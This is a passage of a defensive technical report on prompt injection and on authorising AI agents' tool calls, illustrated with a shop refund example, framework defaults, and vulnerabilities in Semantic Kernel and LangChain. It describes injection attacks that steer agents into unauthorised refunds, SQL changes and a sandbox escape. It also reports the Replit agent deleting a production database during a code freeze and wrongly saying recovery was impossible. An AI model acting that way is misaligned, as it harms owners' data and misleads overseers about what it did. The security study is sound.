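After 100 attempts, the formula's prediction is far too high, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If an attack always works in one scenario out of ten and never works in the other nine, the success rate is 10% after one attempt and still 10% after a hundred, but the formula predicts 65% after only ten. In general, when *p* varies between scenarios but stays fixed within each one, using the average in the formula overstates the share of scenarios that an attacker will eventually break.

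If an attacker learns from failures, *p* rises from one attempt to the next, and the formula's result is too low rather than too high. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes in the competition grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so the participants as a group neither ran out of ideas nor became much more efficient over time. This average over many people and scenarios doesn't rule out rapid learning by one person with one target.

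Directly measuring repeated attempts avoids the assumption. VentureBeat reports such results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and they varied widely with the model's task. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

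For the Beam report, Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained on many known strategies. It made up to 200 attempts in each of 85 scenarios taken from coding agents and personal assistants. Individual attempts rarely worked, but in most scenarios at least one did. Gray Swan reports both the per-attempt success rate and the break rate, which is the share of scenarios where the attacker eventually succeeds. A shop that faces the same determined customer every day needs to know the break rate.

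No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations it will meet, that result would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with attacks working in up to about 2.3% of such situations. Attackers also look for situations where their attacks work rather than choosing at random.

### Whether a model can be the boundary

One response to these figures is to keep improving the models. In July 2026, in a comment that Willison reproduced, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and found this more exciting than any of its other test scores. Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, and they can add classifiers, separate models that check what the main model reads for attacks. Both methods have helped. DeepSeek's V4 Flash carried out the fixed attack in 17.9% of Reflection's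 episodes, and its successor V4.1 Flash did so in none, although an attack that has long been public is the easiest kind to train against.

People who hold this view don't necessarily claim the problem is solved. Anthropic had earlier reported that an attacker who adapted and combined several known techniques succeeded 1% of the time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

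David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave a different view in December 2025. His article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a form and the database runs part of it as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such separation, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". Training, classifiers and labels for untrusted text are all attempts to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't have.

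David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could in principle be fixed, but on this view a language model can only be made harder to confuse. Developers should assume that an attacker may gain direct access to any tool the model can call, and should limit the damage with ordinary software that doesn't use a language model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. David C still recommends measures that make attacks harder, but warns against products that claim to stop them completely.

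Some laboratories and their researchers share the critics' doubts about preventing prompt injection. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Dziemian and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, conclude that better training is not enough and that applications also need protections built into their design.

Models have no built-in separation between instructions and data, so nothing guarantees that they will resist an attack, but this doesn't determine how often they will fail. Failure rates could keep falling for years, and David C says only that there is "a good chance" the problem will never be properly fixed. But falling rates don't guarantee resistance either, especially when the tests use attacks that developers already know.

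A model's resistance to attackers matters less when something else can stop a bad call. An ownership check in the shop's code can refuse the refund on B-52 every time, even if attackers easily mislead the model. Relying on the model's resistance instead would be a risk the shop can easily avoid. But no such check can determine whether a ticket summary is fair or an email to Ana is misleading. For those outputs, a more resistant model may be the best protection.

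Resistance to planted text also doesn't protect against a dishonest user. If Ana herself asks for the money from B-52, there is no injection to resist. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, though strong against injection, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in its tests of agents on security tasks.

David C also passes on a simple design rule from a public discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. In the shop, an assistant that had read the ticket could do only what both Ana and the ticket's author are allowed to do. It could not refund B-52, because that order isn't Ana's, or A-17, because the ticket's author has no claim on it. To give Ana her 40 euros, the shop would have to keep other customers' tickets out of any conversation that can issue refunds.

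## What applications do when a call arrives

The shop's server now has the model's call, `issue_refund("B-52", 900)`. The code that handles it is usually a short loop like this one:

```
repeat:
    response = ask_model(conversation, tool_definitions)
    add response to conversation
    if response contains no calls: return its text

    for each call in response:
        args = parse(call.arguments)
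        tool = tools[call.name]              # look up by name
        check_shape(args, tool.schema)
        # MISSING: may this user do this, with these values?
        result = tool.run(args)
        add result to conversation, under call.id
```

If the parsing, the lookup or the shape check fails, a well-written loop sends the error back to the model, which can try again. The refund on B-52 passes all three, so the next line runs the tool, which pays out 900 euros from the shop's account.

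The missing step takes only a few lines in the loop itself:

```
        if not allowed(session.user, call.name, args):
            add "refused" to conversation, under call.id
            skip to the next call
```

Here `session.user` is the customer who signed in. The shop's code has to take it from the login session, because if it were an argument, the model could fill in any customer's name. For a refund, `allowed` would look up the order, compare its owner with the signed-in customer, and check the amount against what the customer paid.

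### What the loop takes for granted

The application still needs to make the decision, because text that another customer plants in a support ticket can end up in the calls the model makes for Ana, and Ana herself may ask for somebody else's money.

The loop also treats a valid call as safe. Programmers are used to this from ordinary code, where a colleague wrote the call and chose when it runs, so they mostly need a type check to catch mistakes. In a tool call, the model chooses the values while the program is running, from text the shop may never have seen.

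Finally, in this loop, offering a tool amounts to permitting every use of it. Mellafe Zuvic separates the two controls that are merged here. *Capability gating* determines which tools the model is offered. *Per-call authorisation* determines whether a particular call, with its argument values, is allowed for this user in this session. Withholding `issue_refund` from visitors who haven't signed in is capability gating, and it works well for them. But Ana needs the tool for her own order, and once she has it, capability gating can't separate calls for A-17 from calls for B-52.

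OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting can limit which tools the model may call in each request while keeping the full list of definitions in place, so that cached text stays usable. It is still a capability gate. Offering a tool is close to approving a specific call only when the tool is very narrow. For example, if the shop's code has already fixed the order as A-17 and the amount as 40 euros, a refund tool with no parameters can only issue that refund. Offering the tool is then almost the same as approving the refund, although the model could still call it twice.

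### Defaults that run the call

OpenAI's instruction to execute every call makes sense as a description of the protocol, since the model can't continue without a result. The same guide's sample code for applications with several tools picks a function by name, passes it the arguments, and raises an error if it doesn't recognise the name. One of the sample functions, `send_email(to, body)`, only prints its inputs. If a developer follows the comment about replacing the samples with their own services and changes nothing else, the program will email any address the model supplies.

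Many developers don't write the loop themselves because a framework supplies it. In Semantic Kernel, a Microsoft framework, calls run automatically unless the developer chooses otherwise, according to Microsoft's *Function Invocation Modes*. Microsoft also explains that the model receives every registered function unless the developer supplies a shorter list. A manual mode returns the model's chosen calls to the developer's code, which can decide which of them to run, though the sample code for that mode runs them all. Semantic Kernel also has *filters*, code that runs before and after a function, which Microsoft (2024) presented as a way to override an application's behaviour while it is running. Developers could put an ownership check in a filter, but they have to write it themselves.

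Google's guide for Gemini calls execution "your responsibility". But when a developer passes an ordinary Python function to Google's library as a tool, the library calls the function and returns its result to the model by default, according to the notes for version 2.14.0, which Google (2026) released in July. Google's *Class AutomaticFunctionCallingConfig*, from the reference for its Java library, gives the same default and a limit of 10 remote calls unless the developer sets another. Developers can turn the feature off with one setting. Google plans to confine automatic calling in Python to the library's chat module in the next major version, but this adds no step for deciding whether to run each call.

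OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, offers more places to check a call. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes tool guardrails, which examine a call's arguments or its result, and an option called `needsApproval`, which pauses the run until the application approves or rejects the call. Developers can set the option to always pause or, as OpenAI explains elsewhere, supply a function that decides when to pause. Neither check applies to a tool unless the developer attaches it. Input and output guardrails, which are easy to mistake for checks on tools, apply to the agent as a whole. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer, so both could miss a refund made by an agent in between.

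Microsoft's newer Agent Framework sets approval separately for each tool. The blog post *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework* gives the default as `never_require`, which runs the tool without asking. The sample code in Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* also uses this setting, with a comment that this is for brevity and that production code should use `always_require`. Another part of that tutorial sets the user's approval to true in advance, with a note to replace it with real input. OpenAI's sample similarly approves each pending call in a loop. If developers copy either of these approval steps unchanged, the application pauses and then approves the call without a person deciding.

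Two sources disagree about whether LangChain's `on_tool_start` callback can stop a call. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' actions, lists it among the places where a policy can block a tool, alongside hooks in Claude Code, Cursor and CrewAI, and says that the tool waits for the callback to finish. Mellafe Zuvic found that a value returned by a LangChain callback is "not a fail-closed veto", meaning that it doesn't reliably stop the call. Both can be true if LangChain waits for the callback but ignores the value it returns. A developer who relies on this callback should test that a refusal actually prevents the tool from running. The approval middleware in LangGraph, LangChain's companion, is a more natural choice because it is built for pausing calls, but a developer has to add it.

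### An audit of three frameworks

Mellafe Zuvic's findings about LangChain come from an audit that also covered LlamaIndex, another framework for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects models to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of each at fixed versions to find out whether the code checks the actual argument values of a model's call against a policy before executing it, and refuses the call if the check fails.

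LangChain's older route turns the model's output into an object with a tool name and an input, looks up the name in a table, and runs the tool. LangGraph's ToolNode component does much the same. They share code that usually validates the shape of the input, but by default neither then checks an authorisation policy before running the tool. LlamaIndex builds a table of tools, checks that the requested name is in it, and passes the model's arguments to the tool. Its schemas describe the arguments' shape, and a human reviews a call only if the tool's author has written that step.

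The Stripe toolkit's two real limits are a fixed list of permitted actions and the scope of the Stripe key that the developer gives it. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on the model's choice of amount, currency, customer, payment and redirect address. A key that allows refunds can stop an assistant from doing other things with the account, but it can't limit Ana to refunds on her own orders.

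All three therefore restrict which capabilities a model can use, but none checks by default whether the argument values are authorised. Mellafe Zuvic confirmed the reading of LangChain by running its real dispatch code on an imitation merchant account. The test used a fixed output to simulate a misled model. The output contained a call to redirect the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain made the change. The same call failed when ScopeGate, a separate policy check, was placed in front of the tool. A companion test reproduced the default behaviour in LlamaIndex. The finding about Stripe is based on reading the code.

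Because the output was fixed, these tests cover only dispatch and don't measure how often a model would write such a call. The audit also doesn't show how many working applications lack a check, because developers may have added their own. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote servers, which could apply further rules, and reports no software vulnerability in any of the products, only a default that leaves checking to the developer. Mellafe Zuvic also designed ScopeGate and so has an interest in the gap it fills. But the negative finding is easy to verify, since the code is public and the versions are named, and it agrees with the makers' own documentation.

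### Whose job the check is

Framework makers generally leave authorisation to the developers who build applications with their frameworks. Google advises developers to confirm consequential calls with the user and to use suitable authentication and authorisation. OpenAI tells them to put validation "next to the tool that creates the side effect", and warns that applications built with its SDK don't inherit the automatic review in Codex, its coding agent.

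A good argument for this division is that only the shop, not LangGraph, has information about what an order is and who owns B-52. Even strong checking software depends on the application for such information, as *Agenra* (2026) shows. Agenra is a language for writing rules about agents' calls, with a checker whose core functions are backed by mathematical proofs. The application must still supply the tools' schemas and effects, the trusted lookup rules and any approvals, and someone must write each rule before the checker can enforce it.

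Placing the check inside the tool also has a practical advantage, because if `issue_refund` verifies ownership itself, the check applies whether the call arrives through the assistant, the shop's website or a framework that runs everything automatically. But many tools began as internal functions for trusted callers. A refund function written for the shop's staff may never have needed to check whose order it was. When a developer hands it to a model, the function can still do everything it could before, but an employee no longer decides when to call it.

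So the integrator has to write the rule, but a framework can still set a default for when there isn't one. It could block any tool with side effects until the developer attaches a rule or explicitly waives the requirement. The framework doesn't need a definition of an order to do this. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime with the missing step built in, a function that takes each call's tool and arguments, the current state and the active policy, and returns allow, prompt or deny. The policy combines several layers, including safety rules that take precedence over all others and restrictions for a single task, and is designed to keep broad permissions from overriding the task's restrictions.

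In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) argues that frameworks such as LangGraph are built on the assumption that a proposed action is allowed to run, and that refusing it inside the framework is "structurally impossible". The first claim agrees with the audit, but the second is too strong, since OpenAI's approval option, in the same kind of software, holds a call back until the application decides. Fatmi's company makes a product that sits outside the framework, where Fatmi's argument implies the check should go.

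In June 2026, westey-m (2026), a contributor to Microsoft's Agent Framework, proposed in *Python* requiring approval for tools that work with files in a shared store, with an exemption for reading. Most of these tools had defaulted to `never_require`, which, according to the proposal, let an agent alter the files "without any host oversight". The proposal's title marks it as a breaking change, which means existing users may have to update their programs. The more applications are built on the old default, the more work the change creates. This supports the makers' reluctance to change an established framework, but it is also a reason to start a new one with the safer setting.

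### Tools the application never offered

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Takedown* that Anthropic's API did not reject calls to tools that the application had never offered, whereas several other providers' APIs did. Strict mode now prevents this, but Anthropic gives no guarantee without it, so an application that leaves it off shouldn't rely on the API to filter tool names before the lookup step.

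The application can do this itself with almost no extra work, but the loop should search only the tools offered in the current conversation. Suppose the shop runs a staff assistant from the same program, with a tool called `close_account`. If `tools` in the loop contains every function in the program, a call to `close_account` from Ana's conversation will match and run, although her assistant never had that tool. Developers who use a setting such as `allowed_tools` should apply the same shorter list in their own code.

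Calls to unknown tool names are also worth recording. Mellafe Zuvic notes that LlamaIndex responds to an unknown name by sending the model a "not found" message, but doesn't record a security event. Most unknown names probably don't indicate an attack, since models invent functions even when nobody is attacking them. A call that uses the exact name of a real tool the model was never shown is much more suspicious.

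### Calls that run twice

Suppose the shop now checks every call, and Ana's refund of 40 euros on A-17 passes. The shop's code sends the request to the payment company, but the connection drops before an answer arrives. The refund may or may not have gone through. In *Agenra*, an authorised call can fail with its outcome unknown, and the checker doesn't undo anything.

Several parts of the system may now try again. The networking library may resend the request automatically. If it doesn't, the loop returns an error to the model, which may write a second call to `issue_refund`. With automatic calling, this can happen without the first error reaching the developer's code. An application that saves a paused conversation and resumes it later can also repeat a call if it has no record that the call finished.

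Repeated calls can also arrive together, because one response may contain several calls. OpenAI warns that one version of GPT-4.1 nano sometimes calls the same tool more than once in a response, and recommends turning parallel calls off for it. Setting `parallel_tool_calls: false` limits each response to one call, but the model can still repeat the call in its next response. Frameworks differ in how they run several calls from one response. According to Microsoft's documentation, the C# version of Semantic Kernel runs them one after another by default, and the Python version runs them at the same time.

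An ownership check won't stop the second refund, because A-17 belongs to Ana both times. A limit on the total refunded per order should stop it, but can fail when calls run simultaneously. Each check finds no earlier refund and approves 40 euros, so the shop pays out 80. *Agenra* restricts its formal results to one call at a time. It also counts an attempt against a limit as soon as it authorises the call, even if nobody knows whether the call succeeded. This prevents overpayment, but if Ana's refund fails, the limit may block another attempt.

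An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Looking up an order is idempotent, and so is setting its status to "cancelled", but paying out 40 euros isn't. An *idempotency key* makes a payment idempotent. The sender attaches a unique identifier to the intended action and uses the same identifier for every attempt. The receiver stores each key with its result. If it receives the same key again, it returns the stored result instead of paying again.

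The protection depends on what the key identifies. The shop could use the identifier of the model's call, or a combination of the order number and the amount. Or its code could open a numbered claim whenever a customer reports a problem, and use the claim number for any refund that follows:

| Situation | Key: call identifier | Key: order and amount | Key: claim number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network library resends one call | pays once | pays once | pays once |
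| The model calls again after an error | pays twice | pays once | pays once |
| One response contains the same refund twice | pays twice | pays once | pays once |
| Ana is owed two separate refunds of 10 euros on one order | pays both | pays only the first | pays both |

The call identifier is the easiest key to use because every call already has one, but it misses repeats that come from the model. A key made from the order and amount catches those repeats but also blocks a legitimate second refund. The claim number handles all four cases, as long as the shop's code chooses it, because a model allowed to supply the key could supply a new one each time. Mellafe Zuvic's design likewise refuses a payment unless the application's own trusted data includes a key.

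Two calls with the same key may still arrive at the same instant, and a program that first looks for the key and then stores it could let both through, so the receiver has to look for the key and store it in one indivisible operation. In Fatmi's system, the first request to arrive marks its key as pending, and any others with that key wait for the final decision and receive the same one. In a test on a single machine, 64 workers sent the same request a million times, and the system never executed it twice. Fatmi's worked example derives the key from the content of the action alone, as in the table's middle column, so two identical actions would count as one even if the user wanted both.

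That test doesn't cover a failure between the payment and the record of it. If the shop's server crashes at that moment, its records still show the refund as pending, and only the payment company can tell whether the money was sent. The shop should therefore send the key with the payment request. If the payment company also stores keys, the shop can safely resend the request after restarting, and Ana will get her 40 euros only once.

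## Arguments treated as code, queries or file paths

The shop's `search_tickets` tool takes a piece of text from the model and looks it up in a database. The code behind it might build the database query like this:

```python
sql = "SELECT body FROM tickets WHERE subject = '" + args["query"] + "'"
```

Programs query most databases in a language called SQL. The single quotation marks in this query mark where the search text begins and ends. If the model searches for `damaged parcel`, the query works. If it searches for `customer's parcel`, the apostrophe ends the search text early, and the database tries to read the rest as SQL. Here that only causes an error, but an attacker can choose text that makes the database run the rest as a command. This is the SQL injection that David C compared with prompt injection.

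In an *injection*, a value meant as data becomes part of text that an *interpreter* executes, and it changes what the interpreter does. Databases, command shells and programming languages such as Python all have interpreters. File paths have a similar weakness because two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so a file name containing them can lead out of the folder where the file should be.

These flaws are much older than language models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, who surveyed them in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026), conclude that the model usually gives an attacker's text a new way to reach an existing flaw. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) cites earlier studies that found code, SQL and command injection, as well as access to files outside the intended folder, in software built around language models.

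The new route is easy to overlook because search text in a tool call looks like the output of the shop's own system, even if the model copied it from a ticket. When the same text comes from a search box on the shop's website, a programmer knows that a stranger typed it. Strict mode doesn't help, because the schema accepts any string.

### A search filter that ran as code

In May 2026, Microsoft described two flaws of this type in its Semantic Kernel framework, which runs a model's calls automatically by default. Both are listed in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. The first, CVE-2026-26030, has a severity score of 10 out of 10 in its catalogue record, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026).

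Microsoft's researchers demonstrated this flaw with a hotel finder. The model calls `search_hotels` with a city, and the framework filters a list of hotels held in memory before ranking them by similarity. For Paris, the filter was this piece of Python:

```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

A lambda is a small function without a name, and this one returns true for hotels in Paris. The framework built the filter as text, with the model's value between the quotation marks, and passed it to `eval`, which runs text as Python code. A quotation mark in the city name could end the string early, as the apostrophe did in the shop's query, and whatever followed would run as Python on the machine hosting the agent.

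The framework's developers had foreseen this danger. Before running a filter, their code parsed it into a syntax tree, a structured representation of a program, and rejected anything other than a single lambda. It also rejected any lambda containing a name from a list of dangerous ones, and it ran the filter without Python's built-in functions. These protections were not enough, because a lambda can itself contain harmful code, the list omitted several names an attacker could use, and Python code can reach powerful functions without the built-in ones. The developers had assumed they could list everything dangerous in a very flexible language.

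The flaw affects the Python version of Semantic Kernel before 1.39.4, in applications where the search tool uses the in-memory store and its default filter. Version 1.39.4 instead permits only certain functions and certain kinds of syntax, such as comparisons and arithmetic. The filter can refer by name only to its own parameter. Version 1.39.4 still uses a blocklist as an additional layer. For developers who could not upgrade, the recommendation in MITRE's record was to keep the in-memory store out of production.

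A search by city could avoid the problem by using ordinary code to compare each hotel's city with the requested one, so that the requested city never becomes part of a program.

### A file helper exposed by mistake

The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, concerns a *sandbox*, an environment where code can run without access to the machine outside it. Semantic Kernel includes tools that let a model run Python in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. The agent runs on a different machine, the host, where helper functions copy files into and out of the sandbox.

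In the .NET version, the download helper had a label that made the framework offer it to the model as a tool. Microsoft says the label was an accident. One of the tool's parameters set where to save the file on the host, and the helper accepted any location. Microsoft's researchers showed that a misled model could use the helper to save a file where the host would later run it.

The sandbox isolated the model's code, but the design also relied on only the developer's code calling the helper. Once the model could call it too, an unchecked path made it possible to escape the sandbox. The upload helper had a similar weakness in both the .NET and Python versions. It accepted any local path, so a misled model could use it to copy private files, such as login keys, from the host into the sandbox.

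*CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists .NET versions of Semantic Kernel before 1.71.0 as affected. Version 1.71.0 removes the label that let the model call the download helper. When a developer's own code calls it, the helper now works out the full path and checks that the path lies within a permitted folder. Microsoft describes the similar protection for uploads as opt-in, so developers need to check that it is on. Developers who had not yet upgraded could use a Semantic Kernel filter to check the path before either helper ran.

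*PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of flaws in open-source packages, also lists releases of the Python version before 1.39.3 under this CVE number, although its description mentions only .NET. The Python upload helper may be why they are listed. Either way, a Python application that uses the search filter needs 1.39.4.

In February 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation of either flaw in its notes on MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* and on the record for the search filter. But CISA wrote those notes three months before Microsoft published its detailed account. Microsoft also says that upgrading doesn't reveal whether someone has already used a flaw, and advises companies to examine the host's activity for the whole time a vulnerable version was installed.

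### When the model writes the whole query

In the hotel finder, the model supplied one value within a piece of code, but some earlier tools had the model write all of the code. In 2023, NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* described three ready-made LangChain components. One answered maths questions by running Python the model had written (CVE-2023-29374), another ran the model's SQL (CVE-2023-32785), and the third fetched a web address the model had produced (CVE-2023-32786). All three relied on the prompt to keep the model to its task.

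An outside developer publicly reported the maths flaw on 30 January 2023, more than four months before OpenAI announced function calling. LangChain version 0.0.141 blocked the attack that NVIDIA had found on the maths component, and LangChain later removed all three components from its core library. But in October 2025, NVIDIA's security testers still counted running model output through `eval` or a similar function among the most serious problems they repeatedly found.

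Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) studied model-written SQL in more detail in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, building a job-listings site with a chatbot that used LangChain and GPT-3.5. The chatbot's database account had full rights, so the model was the only safeguard. With LangChain's standard prompt, the model wrote any query a user requested, including queries that deleted tables. The researchers then added prompt rules against changing data and reading other people's data, and got past both kinds of rule in all 30 trials. They also planted text in a job listing, which led the chatbot to change another person's record when a different user asked an innocent question.

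They next tested four defences on an online bookshop:

| Defence | What it stopped | Added time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | unauthorised changes | negligible | still allows reading other people's rows |
| Rewriting queries to cover only permitted rows | reading other people's data | 1.87 ms | developers must specify the tables and conditions |
| Putting the user's own data in the prompt beforehand | reading other people's data | 0.7 ms | large amounts of data are costly or don't fit |
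| A second model that checks query results | planted instructions | about 0.4 s | attackers may mislead it too |

Query rewriting works even when an attacker fully controls what the model writes. If the model writes a query for every order in the shop, the rewriting software replaces the table of orders with one containing only Ana's, and the query runs on that. The second model was the only defence that stopped a planted review from distorting the chatbot's answer. In that attack, the harm came from the text the query returned, and the query itself could be legitimate.

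Newer models are harder to mislead in this way. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried techniques like those of Pedro and colleagues on newer models without success, but did not try to improve the attacks. A more resistant model makes an injection flaw harder to reach but does not remove it, so the flaw becomes easier to reach again if the developer switches to a weaker model.

### A tutorial that evaluates its arguments

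Developers can also pick up the mistake from sample code. Prakash (2025), in *Function calling using LLMs*, a tutorial on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, builds a shopping assistant that reads the arguments of a call with this line:

```python
function_args = eval(tool_call.function.arguments)
```

The arguments should be JSON, but the sample doesn't turn on strict mode, so the text may not be valid JSON, and `eval` will run any Python expression it contains. Valid JSON contains only data, so evaluating it can at worst cause an error. JSON looks so much like Python that `eval` usually gives the right result, but it fails on `true`, `false` and `null`, which Python spells differently. OpenAI's strict mode relies on `null` for optional values.

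Prakash's tutorial does warn against using `eval` to choose and invoke functions, because this "poses significant security risks" such as unauthorised code execution. It recommends explicit conditions instead and points to the sample as a demonstration. The sample does select functions that way, but it also passes the arguments to `eval`, which Prakash doesn't mention. A later version of the code removes the problem by using a library that parses the model's response into typed objects, though Prakash presents this change as a way to reduce repetitive code.

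The tutorial also includes a filter that rejects messages containing suspicious phrases. One of these is "new role", so it would reject a message from a customer who wants a suit for a new role. The filter checks only the user's message, so it would miss instructions in a product description. Prakash calls it a basic example and advises developers to start with low-risk operations and add critical ones as their safeguards mature.

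### Repairs in order

Microsoft draws a general rule from its two flaws: "Any tool parameter the model can influence must be treated as attacker-controlled input." An application can follow this rule in stages, starting when it receives the call.

The application should parse the arguments as data, for example with Python's `json.loads`, which returns ordinary values or an error and never runs the text as code. A checker and an executor may still read the same call differently. NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail* describes an MCP library for Go that ignored capitalisation in field names before version 1.3.1, and so could accept messages that a stricter checker would interpret differently. The application should therefore parse the call once, check the resulting object, and pass that same object to the tool.

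**Type and range checks** keep code out of arguments whose valid values are tightly restricted. The shop's order numbers must be a letter, a hyphen and two digits, and a refund must be more than zero and no more than the customer paid. A wrong order number in the right format, such as B-52, still passes.

Free-text arguments are harder to check, because a type check establishes only that they are text. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that searches source code for paths from tool arguments to dangerous operations. It assigns a finding inside a tool a starting confidence of 0.90, and multiplies this by 0.20 if the code contains a protective step. The scanner counts type checks as protective, as well as parameterised queries. If a tool confirms that its input is a string and then runs the string as code, the scanner's confidence could drop to 0.18 even though the flaw remains.

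**Resolve paths before comparing them.** Suppose the shop adds a tool that fetches invoices from one folder:

```python
root = Path("/srv/shop/invoices").resolve()
path = (root / args["file"]).resolve()
if not path.is_relative_to(root):
    raise PermissionError("outside the invoice folder")
```

The second line works out where the path leads, including any steps up to a parent folder and any links to other locations. The third compares whole folder names. Checking only that the path begins with the characters `/srv/shop/invoices` could let through a path that uses two dots to leave that folder, and would also accept a neighbouring folder called `invoices-old`. The tool would be safer still if it took an order number and the shop's code found the file.

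**Keep values out of queries and commands.** A parameterised query fixes the ticket search from the start of this section:

```python
db.execute("SELECT body FROM tickets WHERE subject = ?", [args["query"]])
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the value, so the apostrophe in `customer's parcel` is harmless. Parameters cannot hold table or column names. If the model may choose how to sort the tickets, the shop's code should translate each permitted choice into a predefined column name.

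Shell commands need a similar separation. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), a study of flaws in programs that offer tools through MCP, describes a program that inserted a file path from a tool call into a command run with administrator rights. Most programming languages can avoid the shell by starting another program directly and passing it a list of separate arguments. The receiving program may still treat an argument as one of its own options, so the application also has to check the value.

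If the model writes the query itself, parameters can't protect the query's structure. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend adding a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables and columns, and a parser that rejects destructive queries.

Allowlists are preferable to blocklists, and they should be enforced in code. A developer who forgets a blocklist entry may let an attack through, whereas forgetting an allowlist entry makes a legitimate request fail, and somebody will probably complain.

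Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's experiment shows why the list of permitted addresses belongs in code. They gave models a tool that fetched web addresses from inside a ticket seller's network, and tested whether the models would open internal administration pages. Without any protection, Llama 3.3 70B did so in all 40 direct attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 never did. They then wrote a list of permitted addresses into the models' instructions, which stopped every direct request with all seven models. But when the attack came through a planted review, Llama opened a forbidden page in all ten trials with the list, compared with six of ten without it. The list failed to protect Llama from this attack, though the increase may not mean much because the trials ran one after another in a single conversation.

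The researchers recommend that the model supply only an event's identifier and that the application build the address from it. If a tool must accept whole addresses, the application should convert each one to a standard form before checking it, and refuse internal addresses and unsafe redirects. Network rules that block the server from reaching internal pages still protect those pages if the application's check fails.

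Some tools exist to run code, such as one that draws charts from the shop's sales figures. NVIDIA's first recommendation is to map the model's output to a fixed set of permitted functions, which is enough if the shop only needs a few types of chart. If the model has to write code, that code should run in an isolated sandbox, because checking the text beforehand is a weak defence, as the hotel finder showed.

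The sandbox should contain only what the task needs, and the application has to check every file or request that enters or leaves it. The charting code could run with no network access and a time limit, receiving a copy of the month's sales totals and returning an image. If the sandbox also held the shop's payment key and could connect to the payment company, code running there could refund B-52 without calling `issue_refund`, and the shop's ownership check would never run.

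## Whose authority a call uses

The shop's payment key is a *credential*, a secret or signed token that the payment company accepts as proof of authority. The key covers every order, but the shop could give the assistant a credential that covers less.

### Three kinds of credential

A *service account* belongs to a program rather than a person. The shop's assistant has so far used one for all customers, which lets the refund on B-52 through. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that a service receiving a plain API key can't distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one, or an ordinary call from an injected one.

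An agent whose credential is too broad can do damage without any attacker. In July 2025, during a code freeze, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of an app that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit at the time used the same database for previews, testing and production, so an agent with access for development work could also reach live data. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would separate the databases automatically. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had said this was impossible.

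According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database, and a published app has its own production database. But publishing the app also applies the agent's structural changes to production, including deleted columns and tables, so a mistaken deletion can still reach live data.

The shop could instead have the assistant use *the signed-in user's credentials*. Ana would receive a token when she signs in, and the assistant would send it with each request. The order service would then refuse requests for order B-52, provided it checks who owns each order. The shop would also have to let customers claim refunds on their own orders, which their accounts may not currently allow.

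Many services issue such tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise one program to act for them in another. An OAuth token lists *scopes*, the kinds of action it permits, such as `email.send`. Surapani and colleagues note that an ordinary scope doesn't specify the recipient or the task, so an assistant with `email.send` could email anyone in Ana's name. If a support worker uses the assistant to handle Ana's complaint, the worker's token probably covers every order, so a planted ticket could again lead to a refund on B-52.

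Correct sign-in is also essential when a call uses the user's credentials. On 30 October 2025, ServiceNow, which makes workplace software, fixed a flaw in its AI platform on most of the systems it hosts. According to its advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, someone who had not signed in could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. An ownership check does not stop this, because the request appears to come from the owner. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) lists ServiceNow's AI agents and its Virtual Agent API as affected. The vulnerability database GCVE classes the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges and records no exploitation.

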